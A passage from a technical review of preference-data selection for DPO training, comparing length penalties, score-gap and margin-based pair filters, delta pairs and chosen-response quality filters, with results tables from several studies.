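The table shows the logistic factor that scales each pair's first update, which is 0.5 in ordinary DPO.

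| Chosen minus rejected length | $\alpha=0.005$ | $\alpha=0.01$ | Absolute limit of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| +540 (pair A–D) | 0.063 | 0.004 | 0 |
| +80 (pair B–D) | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| −80 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| −540 | 0.94 | 0.996 | 0 |

At first, the penalty behaves like a gradual one-sided filter. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, it nearly removes A–D, as the 100-token limit does. But it nearly doubles the influence of a pair whose rejected response is 540 tokens longer, whereas an absolute limit would discard that pair.

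Park and colleagues tested the penalty on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with two human preference datasets. In the dialogue data, chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the summarisation data, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Despite these small gaps, ordinary DPO produced answers that averaged about twice the length of those in the data. The penalty brought lengths much closer to the SFT model's.

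A uniform shift has very little effect when lengths differ by only three or four tokens, so the shortcut in the table above cannot explain a doubling. Park and colleagues compared implicit reward with length and found that the length bias appeared mainly on text unlike the training data. There was little or no correlation on the responses in the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in reward on answers that the trained models wrote themselves.

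Both datasets were already close to balanced in average length, yet the models still became wordy, which is evidence against relying on balancing alone. A developer who checks only the lengths in the filtered dataset, or only held-out pairs from the same source, could miss the problem, so developers also need to measure the length of the generated answers.

The experiments also provide evidence on over-optimisation. In a run over two passes of the dialogue data, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, its answer length and divergence from the reference model kept growing, but its win rate did not improve. With the penalty, the win rate rose steadily throughout the run. The final model trained with the penalty beat the ordinary DPO model with answers about half as long and less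 than 40% of the divergence.

Park and colleagues suggest that the early peak comes from DPO quickly exploiting the GPT-4 judge's bias towards long responses. That is plausible, but length is not the only cause, since Rafailov and colleagues still saw win rates peak and decline with a length penalty.

### Discounting or sampling the extra tokens

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduces LD-DPO, which gives less weight to the extra tokens in the longer response. Tokens up to the length of the shorter response count in full, and the log-probabilities of the rest are multiplied by a fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 (this is not the $\alpha$ of the length penalty).

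For A–D, the first 100 tokens of A count in full and the other 540 are discounted. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, A has an effective length of 370 tokens. If the same discount applies to the reference model, the uniform shift of 0.02 gives a margin of 0.54 and a loss of 0.459, compared with a loss of 0.292 in ordinary DPO. At $\alpha=0$ the extra tokens are ignored, and the loss returns to 0.693.

SamPO, a method from Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), randomly samples tokens from the longer response so that both responses contribute the same number of log-ratios. In A–D, it would use 100 of A's 640 tokens. The uniform shift then produces no margin, but the sample can include tokens from any part of A.

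Liu and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback, each in two versions. The "base" version had only their own SFT stage, and the "instruct" version came from the model's developer. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers. The average answer length, in tokens, is in brackets.

| Model | DPO | Length penalty | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
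| Llama 2 13B, base | 6.7% (266) | 7.6% (198) | 8.8% (259) | 10.4% (208) |
| Llama 2 13B, instruct | 25.5% (487) | 26.3% (461) | 26.1% (484) | 28.2% (449) |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 12.6% (235) | 12.2% (155) | 14.6% (200) | 16.8% (144) |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.2% (393) | 41.1% (318) | 40.8% (368) | 44.0% (308) |
| Qwen2 7B, base | 10.2% (204) | 8.8% (168) | 10.9% (187) | 12.1% (155) |
| Qwen2 7B, instruct | 35.6% (437) | 38.9% (365) | 37.1% (399) | 40.9% (356) |

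LD-DPO had the best win rate in all six cases, with answers 8 to 39% shorter than DPO's. The comparison was somewhat biased towards LD-DPO, because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of its discount, and the best value differed between models, but they tried only one strength for the length penalty. That strength, 0.05, was five times what Park and colleagues had used for dialogue. In five of the six cases, the penalised model wrote shorter answers than the model before DPO, which suggests that the penalty was too strong.

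Completely ignoring the tokens beyond the shorter response's length was not the best setting, so some of what judges liked about long answers lay in those tokens. With the Llama 3 instruct model, DPO's answers averaged 393 tokens. The average fell to 352 when the extra tokens were discounted only in chosen responses, 351 when they were discounted only in rejected ones, and 308 when they were discounted in both, which also gave the best win rate. A length limit that leaves pairs with long rejected responses alone may therefore miss part of the problem.

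Their explanation of the cause is less convincing than their results. It relies on the gradients with respect to the two responses' probabilities, which can differ enormously when one response is longer. Much of that imbalance comes from measuring in probabilities instead of log-probabilities, as in the toy model of Yan and colleagues.

### When the penalty reverses the bias

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) reports more recent tests. Its method, bias-adjusted DPO, estimates the strength of the length bias during training. The simplest version adds a learned number, $\theta$, to the margin when only the chosen response has the attribute in question, and subtracts $\theta$ when only the rejected response has it. A response has the length attribute if it contains at least 1.5 times as many words as the other response in the pair. Another version learns a separate number for each annotator.

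They used MultiPref, a dataset in which four of 227 human annotators judged each comparison. To detect length bias, they measured how accurately each model's implicit reward predicted held-out judgements for pairs that differed in length by this definition, then subtracted its accuracy on the remaining pairs. A large positive gap suggests that the model is using length to predict the labels.

| Method | Answer length, 0.5B model | Gap | Answer length, 8B model | Gap |
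|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| Length penalty ($\alpha=0.005$) | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| BA-DPO (one shared number) | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |

The penalty removed most of the added length, but the gap became negative. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that the penalty had reversed the bias, so that the model now preferred the shorter of two responses. This reversal was in the implicit reward, while the answers themselves were still slightly longer than before DPO.

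The form of the penalty explains how this can happen. When several judges compare the same pair and a proportion $p$ prefer the longer response, the loss is lowest where the implicit margin in favour of that response is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\alpha\Delta$$

with $\Delta$ as its extra length in tokens. In MultiPref, the longer response won with log-odds of 0.99, or about 73% of the time. At $\alpha=0.005$, the penalty outweighs that preference once the difference exceeds about 200 tokens, and the model then learns to rank the longer response lower. At 0.02, the strength that Ferrara and colleagues took from earlier work, the crossover comes at about 50 tokens. They found that this setting made the 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers collapse to 138 tokens.

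BA-DPO adds the same amount regardless of the size of the difference, and the learned amount was about 0.8 for the smaller model. Subtracting that from 0.99 leaves a weak preference for the longer response, which is consistent with the small positive gap.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, SamPO shortened AlpacaEval answers relative to DPO for every model, but in the MultiPref experiments it lengthened them for both models. The two sets of experiments used different models and label sources, and neither establishes why the results differ. Matching the number of tokens prevents the uniform shift, but a model can still learn other features of long answers.

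After adjusting for answer length, 70% of answers used Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, at the stronger penalty, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO. Annotators favoured Markdown about as strongly as they favoured length, so when the penalty stopped the model from exploiting length, the model relied more on Markdown. A length filter could have the same side effect, so formatting is worth measuring before and after filtering.

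It is harder to tell which method gave the best answers because, for the larger model, the reward model used as the judge ranked the methods almost exactly by answer length. The gap was meant to avoid this problem, since it doesn't depend on the judge.

Ferrara and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can learn from preference labels. If every annotator favours long answers by the same amount, the labels look the same as they would if long answers were truly better by that amount and nobody were biased. BA-DPO resolves this ambiguity by starting from the reference model with all biases at zero, which in practice attributes most of the shared preference to bias. A filter resolves it through the choice of cutoff. Collecting more pairs of the same kind cannot show whether either choice is right.

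### Maths and code need longer answers

The Ling Team's report *Every FLOP Counts* describes an early trial of length-regularised DPO. Answers became shorter, but overall performance did not improve. Ordinary DPO did better, especially on maths and code. The report gives no scores or penalty strength. The team hypothesises that hard problems need long solutions and that the penalty weakened the training signal from them.

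The arithmetic of Park and colleagues' penalty makes that plausible. If a correct solution is 540 tokens longer than a wrong one, an $\alpha$ of 0.01 cuts the pair's first update by more than 99%. The penalty depends only on length, so it applies even though the extra tokens contain the working. An absolute length limit would discard the same pair.

However, Liu and colleagues report that LD-DPO improved their models' reasoning. This may be because LD-DPO never ignores a pair completely. It gives full weight to the opening of a long solution and partial weight to the rest, so a correct solution keeps some influence however long it is.

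The Olmo 3 team avoided part of this conflict by filtering only chat and multi-turn data, but maths scores were still lower than with DPO without length control. Brevity learned from chat seems to have carried over to maths problems, so leaving maths pairs out of a filter may not fully protect maths performance. Reinforcement learning later raised the released 7-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 23.5 to 44.3. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning after DPO can accept a temporary loss more easily than one who stops at DPO.

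### A small experiment with a length-ratio filter

In *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, Gupta, Kumar and Sinha (2026) report one of the few direct comparisons between filtered and unfiltered pairs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to decide whether social media posts were polarising and to give structured reasons. Deduplication and a length-ratio filter reduced the 721 candidate pairs to 330. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall, and is averaged over the two classes.

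| Training | F1 | Polarising posts missed | Posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.7795 | 158 | 137 |
| DPO on 330 filtered pairs | 0.7889 | 132 | 155 |
| DPO on all 721 pairs | 0.7637 | 64 | 274 |

Training on the 330 filtered pairs helped slightly, while training on all 721 did harm. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to noise in the larger set, but the pattern of errors suggests another explanation. When no response to a post was correct, their rules preferred a false alarm to a missed case, which pushes the model towards flagging more posts. The model moved somewhat in that direction after training on the filtered pairs and much further after training on the full set. More training on equally good pairs could have had the same effect.

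Even if selection mattered, the experiment can't separate the effect of the length-ratio filter from that of deduplication. Separating them would take one run with each rule alone, plus size-matched controls. None of the studies above reports a size-matched control for a length filter.

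## Filtering by the score gap between chosen and rejected responses

A score-gap filter selects pairs by the difference in quality between their two responses. Developers want the model to learn this difference, unlike the difference in length that a length filter acts on. In the invented record, the A–B pair has a gap of half a point on a five-point scale, and the A–D pair has a gap of three points. Researchers disagree about which pair makes the better training example.

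Developers can use the score gap to decide which two of several responses to a prompt to pair, and then to decide which pairs to drop. A recipe can form pairs with wide gaps and drop none, or form pairs at random and keep only those with wide gaps, so evidence about one decision may not apply to the other.

### Two ways to measure the gap

The score gap is $s(y_c)-s(y_r)$, where $s(y)$ is the score that an outside judge or reward model gives to response $y$. The gap stays the same throughout training.

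The implicit margin is computed from a language model and its reference model. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that sorting pairs by this margin is the same as sorting them by DPO loss. The model about to be trained can't be used to sort the pairs, because its margin is 0 on every one. Developers therefore need a second model, called a selector here, that has already been trained with DPO.

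Suppose DPO training raised a selector's log-probability for response A by 3 and for B by 6, and lowered it for D by 4. With a beta of 0.1, the implicit margin is 1.0 for B–D and −0.3 for A–B. The selector's ranking matches the judge's for B–D but reverses it for A–B.

The two measures often disagree on real data too. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) computed both for the pairs in UltraFeedback, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the score gap and a 3-billion-parameter selector for the implicit margin, and found only a weak correlation. For some pairs with large positive implicit margins, the reward model scored the rejected response much higher than the chosen one. Implicit margins from selectors with 1 and 3 billion parameters agreed closely. A pair that counts as small-gap in one paper may therefore count as large-gap in a paper that uses the other measure.

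### How bad should the rejected response be?

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested how best-against-worst pairing performs as the number of responses sampled from the model grows. The experiments used UltraFeedback prompts, two Llama and two Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a reward model to score the responses. Every run used one pair per prompt and one pass over the data, so the runs being compared had the same number of pairs and updates.

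The results below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with length-adjusted win rates from AlpacaEval 2. The middle column gives the expected position of the worst response if scores are normally distributed.

| Samples per prompt | Worst response, in standard deviations below the mean | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 2.3 | 43.0% |
| 400 | 3.0 | 42.0% |

The win rate peaked at 20 samples and then fell, even though the best response improves with more samples and the training loss kept decreasing.

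To find the cause, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt and picked out seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. These seven responses form 21 pairs. They trained each of the four models on each kind of pair, for 84 runs in all. The best results usually came from pairing the responses two standard deviations above and below the mean.

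A smaller test with 400 samples shows how much the rejected response matters when the chosen response is always the best one.

| Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| One below | 48.3% |
| At the mean | 48.2% |
| One above | 42.3% |
| Two above | 28.4% |

The "sweet spot" looks like a broad range, since rejected responses scoring anywhere from the mean to two standard deviations below it worked about equally well. Performance fell on both sides of this range, with a surprisingly abrupt drop on the low side. If the scores were normally distributed, the response two standard deviations below the mean would be about the ninth worst of 400, yet using the very worst instead lowered performance by 7 points.

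Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on outliers. In their theoretical argument, they put the reward model's scores into the DPO loss and show that the loss saturates when the gap is large. But ordinary DPO uses only the two texts and a label, not the scores, so the size of the gap can matter only through the content of the texts. A simpler explanation is that the worst of several hundred responses is often garbled or off-topic. The model can easily learn to avoid such failures, which would account for the low training loss, but it gains little because it rarely produces them anyway.

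The method they recommend uses the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. Their approximation puts it 1.8 standard deviations below, but the formula is accurate only for large samples, and the true figure is about 1.2. This discrepancy hardly matters because of the plateau. With this method, performance mostly improved as the pool grew from 5 to 200 samples, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct's performance declined slightly between 100 and 200.

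The practical gain is modest. With 400 samples per prompt, always rejecting the response two standard deviations below the mean gave 49.1%. The SimPO paper reported 48.2% for ordinary DPO on best-and-worst pairs from only five samples.

### Delta pairs

Sampling both responses from one model limits how far apart they can be in quality. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposed delta pairs, which match a response from a larger model with one from a smaller model and label the larger model's response as chosen, without using a judge. GPT-4o agreed with these labels 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave similar results, except on AlpacaEval 2.

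Preference pairs can improve a model even when neither response is very good. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was trained on responses from two smaller Qwen models, with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters. It scored 0.2 points higher on average than when trained on OLMo 2's own preference data, which relied on much stronger models.

*Olmo 3* gives an example of why the contrast between chosen and rejected responses matters. Its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had already learned as much as it could from imitation, and further SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B made it worse. DPO with Qwen3 32B responses as chosen and weaker Qwen3 0.6B responses as rejected raised its score on the AIME 2025 maths competition from 57.6 to 62.7 and on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, from 67.8 to 75.1. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, fell from 77.9 to 75.9. The team filtered only the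 chosen responses for topic and for mentions of other models' identities, reasoning that a flawed rejected response could still provide a useful contrast.

For their instruct model, they also had a pool of models and a judge, which let them compare several ways of forming pairs.

| Source of the pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| Updated judge pipeline | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models added to the pool | 56.3 |
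| The same, with the worst response as rejected | 57.4 |
| Delta pairs alone | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and delta pairs together | 60.4 |

Here, making the rejected response worse helped each time. The worst response falls at a different point in the score distribution in each study, which can explain why Xiao and colleagues appeared to find the opposite. A pipeline modelled on UltraFeedback typically scores about four responses per prompt, and the worst of four is only about one standard deviation below the mean, well within the plateau, while the worst of 400 is three below. Pairing the best response with the worst can therefore work well with a handful of responses per prompt but poorly with hundreds.

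The responses also come from different sources. The worst response in a mixed pool usually comes from a weak model and contains mistakes that weak models make regularly, while the worst of hundreds of samples from one model is unusually bad for that model. The evaluations differed too, with Xiao and colleagues relying mainly on one chat benchmark and Olmo 3 averaging a broader set. Any of these differences could matter, and varying the number of responses per model in a mixed pool would help to separate their effects.

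*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also favours wide gaps but tries to predict them before collecting judgements. Its selection methods estimate each candidate response's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate, then send pairs that are likely to differ widely in quality to the judge. This reduces the annotation needed to build a dataset, which is a separate benefit from improving training on an existing one.

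### When delta pairs fail

A wide difference in ability between two models does not guarantee useful pairs. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* kept the prompts from OLMo 2's preference data and replaced the responses with delta pairs, in which the chosen response comes from a stronger model than the rejected one. When six models from four families trained on pairs from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B, three got worse, and the others either stayed about the same or improved much less than they did with the original data.

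The researchers then repeated the test on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, for which the prompts had been designed. The original data, which came from many models and a judge, raised its average score by 4.80 points. Delta pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average across several model combinations, including the Qwen3 32B and 0.6B combination used in Olmo 3. All the runs had 1,000 updates and the same batch size, so the amount of training cannot explain the difference.

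Their explanation is that two fixed models differ in style in the same way on every prompt, which gives the model in training a shortcut. Drawing responses from more models, even without a judge, recovered part of the lost performance for most of the models tested. This may also be why Olmo 3 did best with both sources together. Judged pairs from a varied pool weaken the link between one model's style and the chosen label, while delta pairs supply a reliable contrast in ability. If combining the sources also enlarged the dataset, some of the gain could have come from the extra data.

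Separating the difference between the models from the difference between two particular responses makes the two findings easier to reconcile. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) calls these the generator-level delta and the sample-level delta, and studies both in reasoning models. As the model writing the chosen responses got larger, the judged gap between chosen and rejected reasoning widened on all five dimensions measured, and this widening explained the gains on tasks outside the training domain. When individual pairs were ranked by their judged gap, training on the top 5,000 of 16,500 worked as well as training on the full set. This supports the ranking only to the extent that a random 5,000 would have done worse.

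### Four rules for pairs that already exist

Methods differ more in which finished pairs they drop. Four methods from 2025 and 2026 sort pairs by some kind of gap but treat the small-gap pairs very differently.

**Keep pairs with large margins on both measures.** Deng and colleagues call their method BeeS. It works as follows:

1. Train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs, to serve as the selector.
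2. For every pair, compute the score gap with a reward model and the implicit margin with the selector.
3. Clip each value between a lower limit of −2 and an upper limit $U$, then rescale it to a number $p$ between 0 and 1.
4. Combine the two numbers, and keep the pairs with the highest result.

The formula for combining them is

$$P=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

$P$ is 0.99 if both numbers are 0.9, but only 0.5 if one is 0.9 and the other is 0.1. A pair therefore needs support from both measures to rank near the top. The rescaling makes a tie count against a pair. With $U$ at 8, for example, a gap of zero becomes 0.2.

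Deng and colleagues selected 6,000 of UltraFeedback's 61,135 pairs by combining reward-model margin with implicit margin, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 SFT model on them for two passes. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 19.5%, compared with 17.3% for training on the full dataset and 12.3% for training on a random 6,000 pairs. Selecting by implicit margin alone gave 19.3%, so the reward model added little in this case. It added more with on-policy responses, where the combined method scored 21.7% and implicit margin alone scored 18.9%.

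**Drop the pairs that a similar model finds hard.** Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some pairs are too difficult for a given model and do harm even when their labels are right. Their method, Selective DPO, has these steps:

1. Split the dataset into two random halves and train a model with DPO on each.
2. Measure the loss on every pair using the model that did not train on it.
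3. Repeat this twice more with new splits, and average each pair's three losses.
4. Keep the pairs with the lowest losses, and train on them in order from easy to hard.

A low DPO loss means a large positive implicit margin, so this rule is close to that of Deng and colleagues, though it is described in different terms and keeps far more data. On UltraFeedback, with a cutoff of 50%, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama 3 8B and from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral 7B.

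The main comparison does not include a control trained on a random half of the data. But Gao and colleagues also evaluated checkpoints during training, for four models on two datasets with three random seeds. The halfway checkpoint of an ordinary run can serve as a control, since it has trained on roughly the same amount of data, and models trained on only the easy pairs still did better. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs rather than from the order of the easy ones.

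**Keep the pairs with the smallest implicit margins.** *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* recommends nearly the reverse:

1. Take an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that has already been through DPO, along with its SFT version.
2. Compute the implicit margin of every pair.
3. Sort the pairs from the lowest margin to the highest.
4. Keep the first 10%.

The target model was Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model. On all four datasets, length-adjusted win rates were 0.9 to 1.3 points higher with the selected pairs than with a random 10%. On UltraFeedback, the win rate was 18.4% with the selected pairs, 17.5% with the random ones and 18.4% with the full set.

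The theoretical case for the rule is weak. Its developers point out that pairs with small margins produce larger updates, because DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows. But the rule uses the selector's margins, and every pair starts with the same weight in the target model.

The sort also keeps the sign of the margin, so pairs with the most negative margins come before the near-ties. If the selector disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, the rule keeps only pairs whose labels the selector disagrees with. The developers describe negative margins as undesirable.

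**Train on small-gap pairs in a different way.** Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, keep every pair but change the loss for some of them. Their method, MixDPO, uses the scores that came with the dataset, so it needs no selector:

1. Sort the pairs from the widest score gap to the narrowest.
2. Train with DPO on all pairs whose gap is at least 0.5.
3. For the remaining pairs, train with SFT on the chosen response only.

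In UltraFeedback, 7,387 pairs fell below the threshold. Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark judged by a model, fell from 20.4% to 16.6%.

Pang and colleagues compared three ways of finishing the same DPO run: continuing with DPO on the small-gap pairs, dropping them, and switching to SFT on them. SFT gave the best length-adjusted result. This is a fair test of what to do at that point in training, but it doesn't show that small-gap pairs are especially suited to SFT. The SFT stage ignores the rejected responses and uses the chosen ones as ordinary example answers. A short SFT stage on 7,387 chosen responses taken at random might have worked as well.

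The threshold also had to be low. Raising it to 1.5 moved about half the dataset to SFT and cut the length-adjusted win rate to 3.8%, almost the same as before preference training.

The table collects the UltraFeedback results for 8-billion-parameter models. The studies used different judges, starting models and settings, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Rule | Share used for DPO | Random subset | Rule | Full dataset |
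|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large margins on both measures (BeeS) | 10% | 12.3% | 19.5% | 17.3% |
| Lowest held-out loss (Selective DPO) | 50% | – | 24.9% | 18.2% |
| Smallest implicit margins | 10% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| SFT for small score gaps (MixDPO) | 88% | – | 14.4% | 9.4% |

### Evidence for a middle range

Three of the four methods reflect the view that DPO works badly on pairs with small score gaps. Pang and colleagues tested this directly by dividing UltraFeedback into three levels of score gap and training on 5,000 pairs from each. Quality fell as the gap narrowed, and the amount of data can't explain the drop because the three sets were the same size. Xiao and colleagues got a win rate of 34.6% when they paired a response two standard deviations above the mean with one that was one standard deviation above it, compared with 48.2% for the best combination.

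*AIR* recommended moderate gaps, rather than the widest ones, combined with a high absolute score for the chosen response. This recommendation fits the drop that Xiao and colleagues saw at the bottom of the range, because on a fixed scale a very wide gap requires a very poor rejected response. An upper limit on the gap may therefore be worth testing, particularly when the rejected responses come from many samples.

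Selecting pairs with large implicit margins can also fail. Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pairs selected in various ways from a dataset of Reddit summaries. The pairs with the largest implicit margins gave a win rate of 30.8%, well below the 46.5% from random pairs, while the pairs with the largest score gaps gave 66.3%. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, implicit margins did better than score gaps, with 92.3% against 82.3%. The best argument for combining the two measures is that it worked well on both datasets, with win rates of 83.3% on the summaries and 90.3% on the dialogue.

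### Why the results conflict

Results for pairs with very negative implicit margins are the hardest to reconcile. Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the 2,000 most negative pairs in UltraFeedback, and its win rate was 37.0%, compared with 82.9% for random pairs. The small-margin method also selects the most negative pairs first, yet it did slightly better than random selection.

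#### The scorer

One possible reason is the difference between the selectors. Deng and colleagues trained theirs on a sample of the dataset they were filtering, so a very negative margin marks a pair that contradicts the pattern in the rest of the data and is probably mislabelled. The other selector was a finished model, trained elsewhere. Its negative margins may have come from preferences in the dataset that it had never learned, and such pairs could be worth keeping.

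This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by swapping the selectors. Selectors from three model families gave similar results in tests of the small-margin method. However, those were also all finished models, and the tests evaluated reward models trained on the selected pairs, not language models trained with DPO.

Length could also contribute, since long responses can reach more extreme implicit margins. The small-margin method selected pairs that were about 7% longer than average. In the same reward-model test, choosing the longest 10% of pairs gave 73.0% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for random pairs and 75.9% for the smallest margins. Length therefore accounts for some of the advantage, but probably not most of it.

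#### Noisy labels

Label noise is a large part of the reason to prefer pairs with large score gaps, because labels are least reliable when the two responses are nearly tied. Deng and colleagues model the noise as random error added to the true gap and show that it shrinks the learned preferences towards zero. Pairs with large gaps are less likely to be mislabelled, and selecting them counteracts this shrinkage.

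The small-margin method's own results also support this. On SHP, a dataset of human preferences from Reddit, a reward model trained on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins reached 70.6% accuracy, but one trained on the smallest 5% reached only 62.8%. Too little data is unlikely to be the cause, because even 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, roughly three times as many as the UltraFeedback subset that gave 73.3%. The pairs with the very smallest margins were probably the worst, and the 10% subset diluted them with better pairs.

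Gao and colleagues dispute that label errors are the main problem. They reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs in a small, carefully prepared dataset, and performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. But that test can only rule out that most of the labels were wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing every label would leave 70% wrong. And if the pairs were close to ties, reversing their labels should make little difference.

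In their experiments, hard pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs, than in the cleaner dataset. They did some damage in both, so mislabelling may not be the only cause.

#### Model capacity

Gao and colleagues favour the explanation that hard pairs exceed what a small model can learn. They sorted about 7,000 pairs from easy to hard and found that performance peaked after 64% of the data for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and after 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

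In a sorted run, however, the model has also had more updates by the time it reaches the harder pairs. Rafailov and colleagues found that larger models tolerate more DPO training before they decline, even without any sorting, so larger models should peak later under either explanation. Gao and colleagues varied the learning rate for one model, and this neither prevented nor delayed the decline, which is evidence against over-optimisation as the sole cause. Repeating the capacity test with the pairs shuffled within subsets of equal size would distinguish the two explanations more directly.

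Deng and colleagues' results are consistent with model size affecting how much filtering helps. Filtering raised the length-adjusted win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 39.7% to 46.2%, but raised that of the 14-billion-parameter version only from 50.0% to 50.2%.

Model capacity can't explain why the small-margin method worked, though. Its target model had 8 billion parameters, as did one of the models that improved when Gao and colleagues dropped hard pairs.

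#### The training budget

Some of the gains over the full dataset come from training on fewer pairs. On the Skywork dataset, the small-margin method scored 20.6% and the full dataset scored 18.1%, but a random 10% scored 19.6%, so using fewer pairs accounts for more than half of the improvement. On the Reddit summaries, Deng and colleagues' 2,000 random pairs also beat the full dataset, by 46.5% to 36.8%.

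That explanation doesn't explain the BeeS results on the Llama 3 base model, where a random 10% of the data did much worse than the full dataset and the selected 10% did better. The benefit also isn't specific to DPO, since the same selected pairs improved results with IPO, whose loss has a finite target.

Selective DPO did less well in independent tests. When Pang and colleagues ran it on Llama 3 8B, the ordinary win rate rose from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-adjusted rate fell slightly, from 9.4% to 8.9%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses. On the instruction-tuned version, the length-adjusted rate was only 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for ordinary DPO. A gap this large suggests that the settings did not suit the new model and data, but it also shows that the method needs careful tuning.

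Large-gap pairs also carry a risk, because the model can separate them very quickly. When Deng and colleagues lowered beta to 0.01 and trained Llama and Mistral models for two passes over 6,000 large-margin pairs, the models sometimes produced repetitive or chaotic text, and their win rates dropped by more than 10 points. In the Mistral run, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell from about −400 to −1,400, and that of the rejected responses from about −600 to −4,600. This harmful likelihood displacement occurred even though the data had passed a strict filter. Cutting the learning rate from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $3\times10^{-7}$, or stopping after one pass, prevented it.

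## Filtering by response quality, label reliability and prompt

Two pairs with the same score gap can contain responses of very different quality. In the invented record, A–C and C–D both have a gap of 1.5 points, but the chosen response scores 4.5 in A–C and only 3.0 in C–D. Training on C–D pushes the model towards C even if the model can already write something better. A quality filter is meant to remove such pairs. Label checks and prompt filters deal with other faults that the gap may not show, such as the worse response being labelled as chosen or a prompt too unclear to answer well.

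### Comparing the chosen response with the model's own

Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, propose a quality rule without a fixed threshold. Their method, fDPO, starts by training a reward model on the preference data. It then repeats these steps before each pass:

1. The model in training writes one new response to each prompt.
2. The reward model scores the new response and the chosen one.
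3. If the new response scores higher, the pair leaves the dataset permanently.
4. The model trains with ordinary DPO on the remaining pairs.

The standard rises as the model improves, and repeated checks make it stricter. A chosen response that beats 90% of the model's own outputs has a 90% chance of passing one check but only a 43% chance of passing all eight, even if the model never improves.

Morimura and colleagues reason that a bad chosen response does more harm than a good rejected one. Probabilities sum to 1, so making a bad response more likely takes probability away from better ones, whereas making one good response less likely still leaves many other good ones. Likelihood displacement complicates this argument, because DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one.

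The most realistic test used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and two sets of dialogue prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. A quarter of the responses came from the original datasets, and the SFT model generated the rest, which were worse on average. On the helpfulness prompts, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the SFT model's 54.3% of the time after DPO and 62.8% after fDPO. The harmlessness figures were 89.1% and 94.4%. Two people also compared DPO's and fDPO's answers to 50 prompts from each set, and favoured fDPO in 66% of the helpfulness judgements and 60% of the harmlessness ones.

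fDPO ran for up to twice as many passes as DPO but discarded so many pairs that it made fewer updates in total. Shorter training could explain part of the gain, and no control run dropped pairs at random. In smaller experiments on another dataset, however, fDPO stayed ahead of DPO as training progressed, which stopping sooner would not produce by itself.

### Does the chosen response matter more than the rejected one?

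Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses. Their theory treats the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt as independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$. The model that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

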